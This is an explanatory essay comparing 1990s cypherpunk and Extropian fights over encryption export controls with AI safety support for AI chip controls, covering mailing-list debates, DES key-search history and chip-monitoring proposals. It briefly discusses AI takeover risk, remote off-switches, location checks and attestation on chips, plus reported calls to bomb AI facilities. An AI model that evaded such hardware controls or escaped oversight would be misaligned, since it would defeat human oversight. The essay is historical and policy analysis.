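# From opposing encryption export controls to backing AI chip controls: cypherpunks, transhumanists and the AI safety community

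## Encryption, AI chips and the two groups compared

In the early 1990s, selling strong encryption abroad from the United States required a government licence, much as selling arms did. The cypherpunks, a loose movement of programmers, fought that rule. They had allies among the Extropians, a circle of libertarian futurists who hoped that technology would carry people beyond the limits of human biology. Since October 2022 the US government has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Many organisations that worry about catastrophic harm from AI support such controls, and some want further ones, such as identity checks on cloud customers and chips that report their location. These organisations grew partly out of the 1990s circles, and a few of the people are the same. Critics call this a reversal, while supporters of the chip controls answer that chips are very different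 from code.

### Encryption and keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that nobody can read it without the right key, which is a long number. Traditionally, the sender uses the key to scramble the message with a procedure called a cipher, and the recipient reverses the procedure with the same key. If the cipher is good, an eavesdropper who knows it but lacks the key can do little better than try one key after another, and each extra bit of key length doubles that work. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government approved for commercial use in the 1970s, had a 56-bit key, so there were 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys.

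Until then cryptography had been mostly government business. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), policy lay largely with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, and the most advanced techniques were secret. *Crypto Rebels* (Levy, 1993) traces the end of that monopoly to Whitfield Diffie, who had helped to run a shared computer at MIT in the 1960s. Diffie saw that passwords protected users' files there only if the administrators were willing to defy a subpoena. Ordinary ciphers had a similar weakness. Two people had to agree on a key before they could write to each other in secret, and for millions of users that seemed to require a central registry of keys, whose keepers everyone would have to trust.

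In 1975 Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, devised public-key cryptography, which avoided the need for the registry. Each user has a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it, so two strangers can correspond without first sharing a secret. The pair also works as a signature, because if your public key decrypts a message, somebody with your private key must have encrypted it. Three MIT scientists built a working version, RSA, in 1977. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for personal computers that made RSA available to anyone with a modem. He told Levy that it was overseas the day after its release.

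A state has reason to dislike good encryption because it stops intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages and police from tapping telephones with a judge's permission. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that without a guaranteed means of court-ordered interception, encrypted networks would become sanctuaries for organised crime and terrorists. She spoke favourably of key escrow, under which users would lodge copies of their private keys with a third party, who would hand them over on a court's order. Levy sympathised with the cypherpunks but granted that she had a point. However, escrow brought back the trusted third party that Diffie had set out to remove. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) also describes a conflict between intelligence gathering and the security needs of legitimate American firms.

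### AI chips and export licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. A modern AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts those weights using large amounts of text and other data, and nearly all of the computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers often use.

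One such chip is still far too slow to train a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. California's 2025 law on frontier models begins to apply at a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take a single H100 at full speed 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. Finishing in three months would take almost 13,000 chips at full speed. Real clusters reach perhaps a third to a half of their theoretical speed, so a developer would need more like 25,000 to 40,000, all joined by very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange results. People in the field call computing power "compute". A cluster of that size costs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas PGP fitted on a floppy disk. The trained model's weights, however, are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

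An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign places or persons. Suppose a firm in Ohio makes a thermal camera sensitive enough to be on the government's list. Before the firm ships one abroad, it applies for a licence and states who the buyer is and what the camera is for. The licensing office may agree, attach conditions or refuse. The firm may also need a licence to email the design drawings to the buyer, or to show controlled drawings to an engineer in its Ohio office who is a foreign citizen without permanent residence. The law treats showing her the drawings as an export to her home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

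When Levy wrote, cryptographic tools were on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and bombers. He also reported that people were selling strong encryption packages on the streets of Moscow. Export lawyers call this foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a controlled item from suppliers outside the control. It matters as much for chips as for code, because refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the item elsewhere.

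### The cypherpunks

Eric Hughes, a software engineer, and Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, started the cypherpunks with a meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 1992. John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems and a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, hosted their mailing list. Jude Milhon, a writer and programmer, came up with the name, a pun on "cipher" and "cyberpunk". The list had nearly a thousand members at some point in the 1990s, according to *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022). Their politics ranged from anarcho-capitalism to socialism, but they shared an opposition to limits on encryption and to mass surveillance.

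May wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), the movement's most radical text, in 1988 and read it aloud at the founding meeting. He predicted that people would soon trade and sign contracts over networks without learning each other's legal names, and that nobody would be able to trace them. People would rely on reputation instead of identity, and governments would lose much of their power to tax, regulate and keep secrets. He named tools such as tamper-proof boxes and zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. He expected the state to resist by citing national security, drug dealers and tax evaders. He conceded, "Many of these concerns will be valid", and listed a trade in national secrets and even markets for assassination among the likely results, but argued that none of this would stop the technology from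 spreading.

*A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, which Hughes dated 9 March 1993, is milder in tone. He defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world" and gave the example of a man buying a magazine with cash, where the clerk has no need to know who he is. Electronic payment destroys that privacy unless somebody designs it otherwise, and Hughes expected no help from governments or corporations, since both benefit from knowing things about people. His answer was that "Cypherpunks write code". Gilmore had told a conference in 1991 that he wanted privacy guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". In an early *draft FAQ* for the list, Raymond (1993) put the political premise more bluntly, writing that those who control things always seek more control, and that governments and companies alike will push for security standards that protect themselves.

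These texts combine a moral claim with a forecast. The moral claim is that encryption is a private act and the state has no business regulating it. The forecast is that regulation will fail, because software can be copied for free and, as Hughes put it, laws reach only as far as a nation's border. A person can accept one without the other. Someone could fully accept the moral claim yet think the forecast does not hold for factory-made chips, or accept the forecast about code and, like Denning, regret it.

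### The Extropians

Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a fellow graduate student who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They coined its title as the opposite of entropy. A mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, on the dating of J. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. (J. Hughes is a different writer from the cypherpunk Eric Hughes, and a critic of the Extropians from within transhumanism, the wider movement for enhancing human beings through technology.)

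The version of the circle's creed that More (1996) posted to the list, *The Extropian Principles*, had five headings, including Boundless Expansion and Dynamic Optimism. Another, Spontaneous Order, bears on export controls. Under it, More held that no group of experts can understand an economy well enough to direct it, that free markets spread power and carry information better than any planner, and that coercion is unacceptable even "for the purported 'good of the whole'". He criticised the state most sharply on a narrower matter, its power to judge for people which experiments on their own bodies are safe. He also opposed environmentalists who, in his view, issued irresponsible predictions of doom and tried to stop progress. Yet people from this list later asked governments to restrict a technology because it might end in catastrophe.

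Still, More (1998) revised the creed in a new version of *The Extropian Principles*, replacing Spontaneous Order with a principle called Open Society. He now favoured the rule of law and opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power", but remained sceptical of political solutions. Members' views seem to have changed less. J. Hughes cites a poll of list participants from early 2002 in which 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or anarchist. Respondents were self-selected, but the result matches his own reading of the list's messages.

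May was among those who belonged to both circles. In November 1993 a man who had been reading the Extropians' list for some time wrote that everyone there seemed to think government intervention undesirable, and asked what they should do about it. May (1993) replied by reposting *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* and recommending the cypherpunks' list, but warned that many of its members were not anarcho-capitalists and that some mainly wanted to take power away from multinational companies. He expected people such as supermarket clerks to go on paying taxes, but less willingly once they learned that consultants and writers were hiding their income. May thought a government could prevent this only by police-state methods: a ban on unapproved encryption, inspection of data packets on demand, and perhaps a compulsory "license plate" on every packet, though he admitted that the last idea was speculation.

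### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse or through systems that people can no longer control. It descends only partly from the 1990s circles. Some members of the two lists later wrote about the dangers of AI, and some of the community's early institutions and habits of argument came from those circles. J. Hughes complained that Extropians tended to dismiss catastrophic risks as easy to fix or worth taking, but he also described a gentler branch of transhumanism. In 1997 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, organised the World Transhumanist Association, which tolerated more political variety. Its declaration, which More helped to draft, said it would be tragic if technology were needlessly prohibited,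 or if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technology.

The AI safety community also drew people from outside cypherpunk and transhumanist circles. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, brought in philosophers and donors. Researchers came from academic machine learning, and security policy specialists with no libertarian past came from governments and think tanks. An AI safety organisation that backs chip controls is therefore not necessarily breaking with a cypherpunk inheritance, since it may never have had one.

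The AI safety community is also divided over the chip controls. Many of its organisations support them to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments, or to give the world time to make AI safe. Others with the same fears about AI think the controls give states and a few large companies too much power, or will intensify a race between the United States and China.

The table compares the disputes of the 1990s with their present counterparts. In some rows, the government turned to a similar instrument in both periods. In the rows on digital cash and zero-knowledge proofs, a cypherpunk tool or aim has survived, and the new proposal either conflicts with it or puts it to a new use.

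| 1990s control or technology | AI counterpart | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for strong encryption | Export licences for AI chips | Similar legal instrument, for software then and mainly hardware now |
| Limits on sharing encryption code with foreigners | Limits on foreign access to AI models and their weights | Both raise the question of whether code is speech |
| Anonymous digital cash | Know-your-customer rules, under which cloud providers must establish who their customers are | Opposite aims |
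| The "license plates" on data packets that May feared | Location verification, which checks where a chip is | Tracing of messages then, of machines now |
| The Clipper chip, a 1993 government design for encrypted telephones with key escrow | Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which report on or limit a chip's use, including remote off-switches | Official access or control through the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proofs and tamper-proof boxes as shields against the state | Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation (a chip's signed report of what it is running) as evidence that developers keep to compute limits | Same techniques, new purpose |

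## Members of the 1990s mailing lists who later wrote about AI risk

Calling the AI safety community's support for chip controls a conversion implies that some people who argued against government limits on encryption in the 1990s now argue for limits on computing power. Much of what the cypherpunks and Extropians wrote survives in public archives, so researchers can look for such people by name.

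Membership of a list is, by itself, weak evidence of a person's politics. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a search tool for the old messages, counts about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. It lists notable members including Nick Bostrom, Wei Dai, Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Nick Szabo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well as Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of academic AI research. This group is too varied to suggest a shared politics. In *Crypto Anarchy*, May (1994) wrote that libertarianism was easily the most common ideology on the cypherpunks list, but that several members found the likely results of untraceable communication disturbing.

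### An argument about policing AI in 2000

The Extropians' list was one of the first places where people argued at length about superhuman machines. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity there with Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who had popularised the term. It refers to the point at which minds smarter than ours make the future unpredictable. Among other things, they discussed whether people could understand such minds.

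In 2000, people began actively disputing whether anybody should prevent them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems, which made it hard for engineers to dismiss him. Trei (2000), writing from an address at the encryption company RSA Security, alerted the cypherpunks under the subject line *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, but urged them to consider the essay seriously.

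That same month the Extropians were arguing over whether one of their members, den Otter, wanted to outlaw AI. Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan for building an AI began with a better programming language and a good debugger, and asked whether den Otter meant to outlaw debuggers. Den Otter (2000), who shared the list's low opinion of prohibition, replied that "outlawing never stopped anything" and that he had never asked the state to curb AI. He wanted private citizens to approach the leading AI scientists and their funders and explain that the work might wipe out humanity.

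In late September, Eugene Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address, wrote that he "would literally nuke individual facilities" if an AI project posed a convincing threat. He compared himself to the Peacers, who suppress dangerous technology by force in one of Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked how Leitl could be so sure that he knew better than the people running the facility. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a new organisation that hoped to build "Friendly AI", a superhuman machine designed to be benevolent. Within the hour he added, in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (Yudkowsky, 2000), that he had no great faith in the competence of whoever built the first AI, but that "any system of coercion" would only make matters worse. "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope," he wrote. He proposed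 instead to publish what he knew about Friendly AI and to try to build it first.

They went on to argue about whose mistake would be worse. Leitl reckoned that if he was wrong, some researchers would die, whereas if the researchers were wrong, everyone would. Yudkowsky (2000) rejected this comparison in a message of 1 October, because if Leitl stopped a good AI, the planet might fall to "grey goo", runaway self-copying nanomachines. He evidently expected a friendly superintelligence to protect people from such things, which made delay dangerous too. Two days later, in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked a question that advocates of a pause still have to answer: if governments outlawed AI, nanotechnology and the copying of minds into computers, where would humanity be after that, and how would it ever leave the danger behind?

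Brian Atkins, director of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, brought encryption into the thread. Atkins (2000) wrote that a government would want to permit ordinary smart software and forbid only the work that might lead to general intelligence. He asked whether it would watch every line of code that every hacker typed, "in an era of super-strong encryption and electronic privacy (we hope)". Atkins used the cypherpunks' forecast that states cannot police code to argue that they could not police AI.

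Leitl (2000) answered that intelligence is "not only a software problem". He argued that below some threshold of memory and speed, even perfect software would not get past human level. Today's chip controls rest on a similar premise, since a government that cannot monitor code may still be able to monitor large machines. But Leitl did not propose licences for processors. He thought nobody should regulate AI until it came near the threshold, and he feared that the internet's computers combined were already powerful enough if a worm could harness them. He also conceded that enforcement would be "nasty" and would soon break more than it accomplished, because the threats were small and people would rebel. When Atkins wrote "we hope" about strong encryption and privacy, Leitl replied "We hope." So at least one person on the list wanted both private communication for everybody and force against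 dangerous AI projects in the same week of 2000.

Rogers (2000), another contributor who opposed the state, called regulation of AI "a fruitless strategy" and objected to it on principle. But Fabulich (2000), replying in the same thread, quotes him as wanting the builders of an AI to limit its computing power with "hard resource constraints" until better safeguards existed.

### Yudkowsky and Dai

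Yudkowsky changed his mind more than anyone else in these records. On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites* a web page whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" That December, another member feared that a far more intelligent AI might start Armageddon just to be rid of annoying humans. Yudkowsky (1996) dismissed this as a classic case of unimaginative thinking in a message of 28 December. By the end of 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) had written on another list, SL4, that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He had come to think that a superhuman machine would be kind only if somebody managed to make it so.

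Yudkowsky's view of coercion changed too, though the older posts do not show exactly when. In a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, he called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and for governments to track all sales of GPUs, the type of processor that includes AI chips. In January 2026 he met Max More and two other veterans of the list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, for an online debate. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that did not comply. He would count it a success if humanity survived, even if that meant a conventional war.

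In 2000 Yudkowsky told Leitl that there should be no more talk of nuclear threats. He now accepts something like Leitl's remedy, but with governments acting under a treaty instead of one man judging one laboratory. He explained in 2026 that nobody can inspect the inner workings of current models and that he regards Friendly AI as a failed project. That argument does not require a new opinion about encryption, and his early posts against coercion are about AI builders and free enterprise. He has changed his mind about AI and about using force against its builders, but these posts do not show that he fought in the crypto wars and later changed sides.

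The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records Wei Dai's posts to the cypherpunks mailing list from 1994 to 1998, the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, and LessWrong, which became the main forum for arguments about AI risk, from 2009 onward. He wrote Crypto++, a free library of encryption code, and proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin. His home page lists both his anonymity systems and his writing on AI safety.

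In *law vs technology*, a message of 10 February 1995, Dai (1995) described a belief that he had been assuming, "perhaps incorrectly", most cypherpunks held. They believed, he supposed, that every government sooner or later tries to reduce its subjects' freedom, so it is better to build technology that makes this impossible than to lobby. Critics who look for a contrast tend to cite this passage, but Dai's own argument was more modest. He argued that plenty of people were already lobbying for privacy, so a cypherpunk with a few spare hours would do more good by writing tools.

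In September 1997 he wrote to the list that many of them thought a ban on encryption was inevitable, and he wondered whether delaying it was a good thing. Cypherpunks who replied reasoned differently about enforcement. Cantsin (1997), a pseudonymous writer using an anonymising service, thought in *Re: sooner or later* that a ban would hardly matter, because people would keep using encryption wherever it was safe, as they had kept growing marijuana. Dai suggested that a ban might be repealed, as Prohibition had been. The answer, *Re: sooner or later* (1997), apparently from Timothy May, disputed that trouble with enforcement would ever lead a government to withdraw such a ban, since it had not done so with drugs.

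In recent posts in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that some of the dangers of AI probably cannot be reduced to an acceptable level without a pause of several decades, which no individual could bring about by writing code. He has in mind problems that would remain even if no AI ever seized control: whether AI systems can suffer, how to resist machine persuasion, and the tendency of advanced AI to concentrate power. He thinks the underlying philosophical questions may take decades to answer, which is a reply of sorts to Yudkowsky's question about winning. He criticises Yudkowsky's early strategy of racing to build a friendly AI before somebody built an unfriendly one, and says he argued against it from the beginning.

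A pause that long would need governments, which the cypherpunks Dai described in 1995 did not trust. But he still fears concentrated power, and that is now one of his reasons for wanting the pause. His case there is about how long the problems will take, and he does not propose a way to enforce the delay. He may accept limits on chips, because a pause would be hard to police without them, but that is a guess rather than his stated position.

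### Members who doubted the controls or the danger

Hal Finney, who had worked on the early development of PGP, considered how governments might treat AI. He expected businesses to start using improved AI immediately, so the public would see its difficulties long before anything superhuman appeared. If people then feared the dangers more than they valued the opportunities, he thought there might well be "Turing Police" (a name from a William Gibson novel) to enforce limits on research. When Atkins took this for advocacy, Finney (2000) replied, "I was predicting, not recommending."

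Hal Finney was unsure that AI was as dangerous as Eugene Leitl thought. In *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, Finney (2000) listed the assumptions needed to reach Leitl's catastrophe: that the process would produce an AI at all, that its self-improvement would not hit a bottleneck, that it would want to wipe out humans, that it would succeed, and "that this will be a bad thing". Molloy (2000) quotes him distinguishing mindless grey goo from a curious, exploring form of life that took humanity's place. According to Prisco's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, the Alcor Life Extension Foundation cryonically preserved Finney on 28 August 2014. That was eight years before the first broad US controls on AI chips, so any claim that he would have supported or opposed them is speculation.

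In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether preserving police wiretaps was worth the cost to telephone users. He backed Finney on the list, arguing that any scheme of values which looks beyond human DNA leaves room for non-human successors (Hanson 2000). His best-known disagreement with Yudkowsky took place in blog posts and a live debate in 2011, which the two published together as a book. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself very quickly and leave everyone else behind, while Hanson expected slower progress spread over many competing systems. If Hanson is right, a government has less reason to fear one project in one cluster, but that is an inference from his position, since the debate was about the speed of growth and not chips.

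Nick Bostrom took the danger from AI seriously and brought it to a far wider public with *Superintelligence* (2014). His most famous example, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, may have begun among the Extropians, since both Sandberg and Yudkowsky said at the 2026 debate that they might have thought of it first. His book, his years on the list and his worry about AI are not evidence that he supports export licences.

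Max More has changed least. In the 2026 debate he stressed the danger of doing without advanced AI, which might save everyone now alive from dying of ageing. This resembles Yudkowsky's grey goo argument of 2000 that stopping AI also has victims. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More calls the precautionary principle (restraint when harm is uncertain) "disastrous" and says he created a "Proactionary Principle" to oppose it. Mindplex describes his side as preferring several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for near-certainty, so More and his allies accept that AI carries risks but deny that these justify stopping it.

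Szabo and Perry Metzger also belonged to both circles. Szabo, who designed bit gold, another forerunner of Bitcoin, spoke about smart contracts at the Extropy Institute's conference in 2001. Metzger ran a mailing list on cryptography, and a CryptoCoinsNews article on Bitcoin's Extropian roots calls him an uncompromising libertarian, then and later. These facts don't establish either man's views on AI risk or chip controls, so they can't show whether he changed his mind about export controls.

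### Changed minds and new members

Of these people, Yudkowsky clearly came to accept coercive limits on computing power, and Dai came to favour a long pause. Leitl had favoured force all along. This sample is small and biased toward people who became famous, and we know very little about most of the 2,000 others. It does not support the idea that encryption activists came to favour chip controls as a group.

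The timing also fits poorly with the idea that fear of AI was enough to turn libertarians into regulators. Yudkowsky had given up his faith in benevolent superintelligence by 2004, yet for most of the next two decades people who shared his fear seem rarely to have asked governments to restrain AI. In December 2022, two months after the first broad chip controls, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* still complained of how little interest there was in the subject, though it acknowledged that its author saw only her own corner of the AI safety community and that things might be different in Washington. It seems more likely that support for regulation grew because rapid progress in AI made the danger look close, at a time when many newcomers who had never opposed regulation were also joining the community.

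Nobody appears to have counted these newcomers, so it is uncertain how much of today's support comes from them. Max More remarks that the Extropy Institute started with no money, years before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". Organizations funded on that scale hire staff who were children in the 1990s. Somebody could test this by checking who wrote and signed proposals for chip controls against the old lists. Dai announced in a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of early ideas about AI risk, that he had put a copy of the Extropians' archive online so that search engines could index it. A match would show only that a person had once posted there, so somebody would then have to read the messages.

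## Limits on encryption exports in the 1990s and why they were dropped

When the cypherpunks first met in 1992, American firms needed the State Department's permission to sell strong encryption abroad. The government relaxed this system in stages, mostly by letting firms easily export encryption with longer keys, and dropped most of it in January 2000.

### Licences from the State Department

The State Department administered the Munitions List, while the Commerce Department had a separate list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Sellers much preferred the Commerce list. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an independent National Research Council study requested by Congress, compares the two. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, could refuse a licence only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether similar products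 were available from foreign firms. An exporter could challenge its decision before a judge. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and could disregard foreign availability. No court reviewed its decisions, and applicants did not always learn the reasons for a refusal, which might be secret.

The NSA judged the security risk of each encryption product, and the State Department could add its own objections. In one case, a US bank wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

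Officials told the study committee that they approved nearly every application. Firms replied that they never submitted applications that officials had informally warned them would be rejected. Some firms would criticise the system only in confidence, because they feared a complaint would hurt their next application.

Export rules were looser for some uses. Banks could obtain encryption of any strength for money transactions, and products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering fell under the Commerce Department. US companies could usually get licences for their own foreign offices, though one was still waiting after more than a year for an approval that its government contacts had expected to be a formality. Until February 1996, Americans needed a temporary export licence to take encryption software on a business trip, although the Clinton administration had promised to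 fix this two years earlier.

### Key length and the 40-bit allowance

In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, on mass-market software. Programs that used the commercial ciphers RC2 or RC4 with a 40-bit key would go directly to the Commerce list. Among other conditions, the State Department required that users be unable to alter the encryption, and that the vendor encrypt test data with a key the department supplied and return the correct result.

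Another condition limited public-key cryptography, which most programs use only at the start of a conversation, to agree on a secret key for a faster, ordinary cipher. Its security depends on a very large number called the modulus, which could be no longer than 512 bits in exported software. A 512-bit modulus is much weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possible value. The National Research Council's committee thought that even a 56-bit cipher key needed a modulus of about 1,024 bits to protect it.

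The committee looked for an analytical reason for choosing 40 bits, found none, and concluded that the figure was probably a political compromise.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's web browser. The message was an order form with a made-up name and address. He found the key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January an MIT undergraduate did the same on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tried about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every possible key would have taken 15 days.

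A 56-bit key, the length in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 65,536 times as many values. The student's computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try them all. But general-purpose computers are slow at this, and in 1998 John Gilmore's group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine only for searching keys. According to O'Reilly, which published the group's book about the project, each custom chip held 24 search engines, and each engine tried 2.5 million keys a second. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, the machine used more than 37,000 engines. Each engine decrypted a piece of the message with one key after another, and passed any key that gave a plausible result to an ordinary PC for a stricter check.

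The machine cost less than $250,000 and took under a year to build, according to EFF. In July 1998 it won a contest set by the encryption company RSA, after searching more than 88 billion keys a second for 56 hours. The team was somewhat lucky, since the machine had covered only about a quarter of the possible keys. Earlier that year a group effort had needed 39 days to win the same contest, though Diffie (1998) notes in his foreword to EFF's *Cracking DES* that this search had to cover 85 per cent of the keys. In January 1999, as the book recounts, the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs on the internet together found a DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

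The table shows how long a complete search would take at 88 billion keys a second. The machine could test only DES keys, so the other rows assume an equally fast machine for other ciphers.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

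The 128-bit row shows why the dispute was so bitter. Adding a few bits to a key barely slows the program, but it can turn a message that is easy to read by exhaustive search into one that can never be read that way. The government could hope to keep up with 56-bit keys by buying better machines, but no budget would let it try every 128-bit key.

### Phil Zimmermann and the printed code

Phil Zimmermann had meant to give PGP away on diskettes, but somebody else posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of internet discussion groups. Zimmermann had said that nobody should download or use it outside the United States, but in 1993 he came under criminal investigation over whether he had broken the export laws. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

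The National Research Council's committee thought the government was worried less about the program itself than about how many people might use it. The committee observed that two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten national security, but 20 million might. The regulations did not mention the number of users, so the government had to rely on their very broad wording about exports.

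In a second case, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several ciphers, and the floppy disk containing the same code that came with it in the United States. The department let him export the book but not the disk. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. The committee defended the distinction on the grounds that typing in the code takes work and introduces errors, and that a policy of denial relies on many small obstacles, none of which has to be decisive. Allowing the disk would also have made it hard to refuse other software.

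PGP's supporters then used the book exception deliberately. In 1997 PGP's publisher printed the source code of a new version, about 6,000 pages, and exported the books legally. Volunteers in Europe, led by Ståle Schumacher in Norway, scanned the pages, corrected the errors and compiled an international edition. The proofreading took many hours, but only one group had to do it, and everybody else could copy the result. The committee had already written that the export rules, when "pushed to an extreme", looked "manifestly ridiculous".

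### The government's case and the 1996 report

The government had a better case than these episodes suggest. Much American intelligence came from searching huge volumes of unencrypted foreign communications for the few messages of interest, which would become far harder if most traffic were encrypted, even weakly. An agency could therefore accept a few skilled foreigners using PGP, but would lose a great deal if every office program encrypted its messages automatically.

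Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would reduce their ability to listen in, and they wanted to delay this. Licensing also let the government learn how American products worked, because vendors had to explain their products to sell them abroad. It gave officials some influence over the designs too.

The police had less direct interest in export controls, because most of their wiretaps were in the United States, where Americans could legally use any encryption they liked. But the FBI told the committee that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption there too. Privacy campaigners objected to this effect because Congress had never voted to limit encryption within the country.

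Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and those 13 concluded that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without the classified details. At the end of May 1996, Gilmore sent the committee's recommendations to the cypherpunks list in *NRC Cryptography Report* (Gilmore, 1996). The first was that no law should bar the manufacture, sale or use of any encryption within the United States. The fourth, which was less welcome on the list, was that the government should progressively relax export controls but not eliminate them.

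The National Research Council wanted the government to make 56-bit DES easily exportable and to let approved foreign companies buy stronger products if they agreed to hand over decrypted information in response to lawful requests. It expected encryption to spread eventually whatever the government did. In the meantime, it thought foreign buyers would accept American products with DES, which would be better for American intelligence than if they bought stronger encryption from foreign firms. Keeping some controls would also "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

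The committee judged that DES was likely to be good enough for another decade, since only the most determined and best-funded organisations could search its keys. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that did so for the price of a house. According to O'Reilly, Gilmore concluded that almost anybody could now afford such a machine, and he predicted that within five years a teenager might build one for a school science fair. The committee had allowed for faster chips, estimating that searches would become about 1,000 times easier every 15 years, but it seems to have misjudged how cheaply a small team could build a special-purpose machine.

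### Arguments against the controls

Opponents first argued that the controls were futile because comparable products were available abroad. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, kept a running survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, by March 1996. It judged the foreign products to be about as good as the American ones. The committee was sceptical because the company had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products and relied on brochures and manuals for the rest. Some products had serious flaws. One British program accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli product had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. The committee added that American products were not necessarily safer.

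In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA published their own survey and reported finding no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption. The two surveys are consistent because Trusted Information Systems included tools that people buy specifically to encrypt files or messages, while the government looked for products such as word processors that happen to encrypt. A foreigner who wanted encryption in 1996 could easily find it, but one who had never thought about it was unlikely to get it by accident. The supply kept growing, and in June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

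The second complaint was that Americans got weaker security at home. A separate domestic version added costs, mainly for marketing and support, so many firms sold one weak version everywhere. Netscape's boxed browser, sold in the United States and Canada, supported 128-bit keys, but Netscape limited its free download to 40 bits because foreigners could get it. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft had permission to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not bother. It concluded that export controls had weakened the encryption in many products on sale in the United States. Even Americans with strong encryption were at risk, because an eavesdropper could attack the same information at a foreign partner's end.

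Software companies cared most about lost sales, but nobody knew how large these were. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated that $6–9 billion in revenue was at risk. A survey that the Software Publishers Association cited found $160 million of known losses in 1993. Losses were hard to measure because a foreign company might choose a German database over an American one for its encryption, its price or the German firm's local office, and the losing bidder seldom learned which. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it thought that a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum and that the figure would grow.

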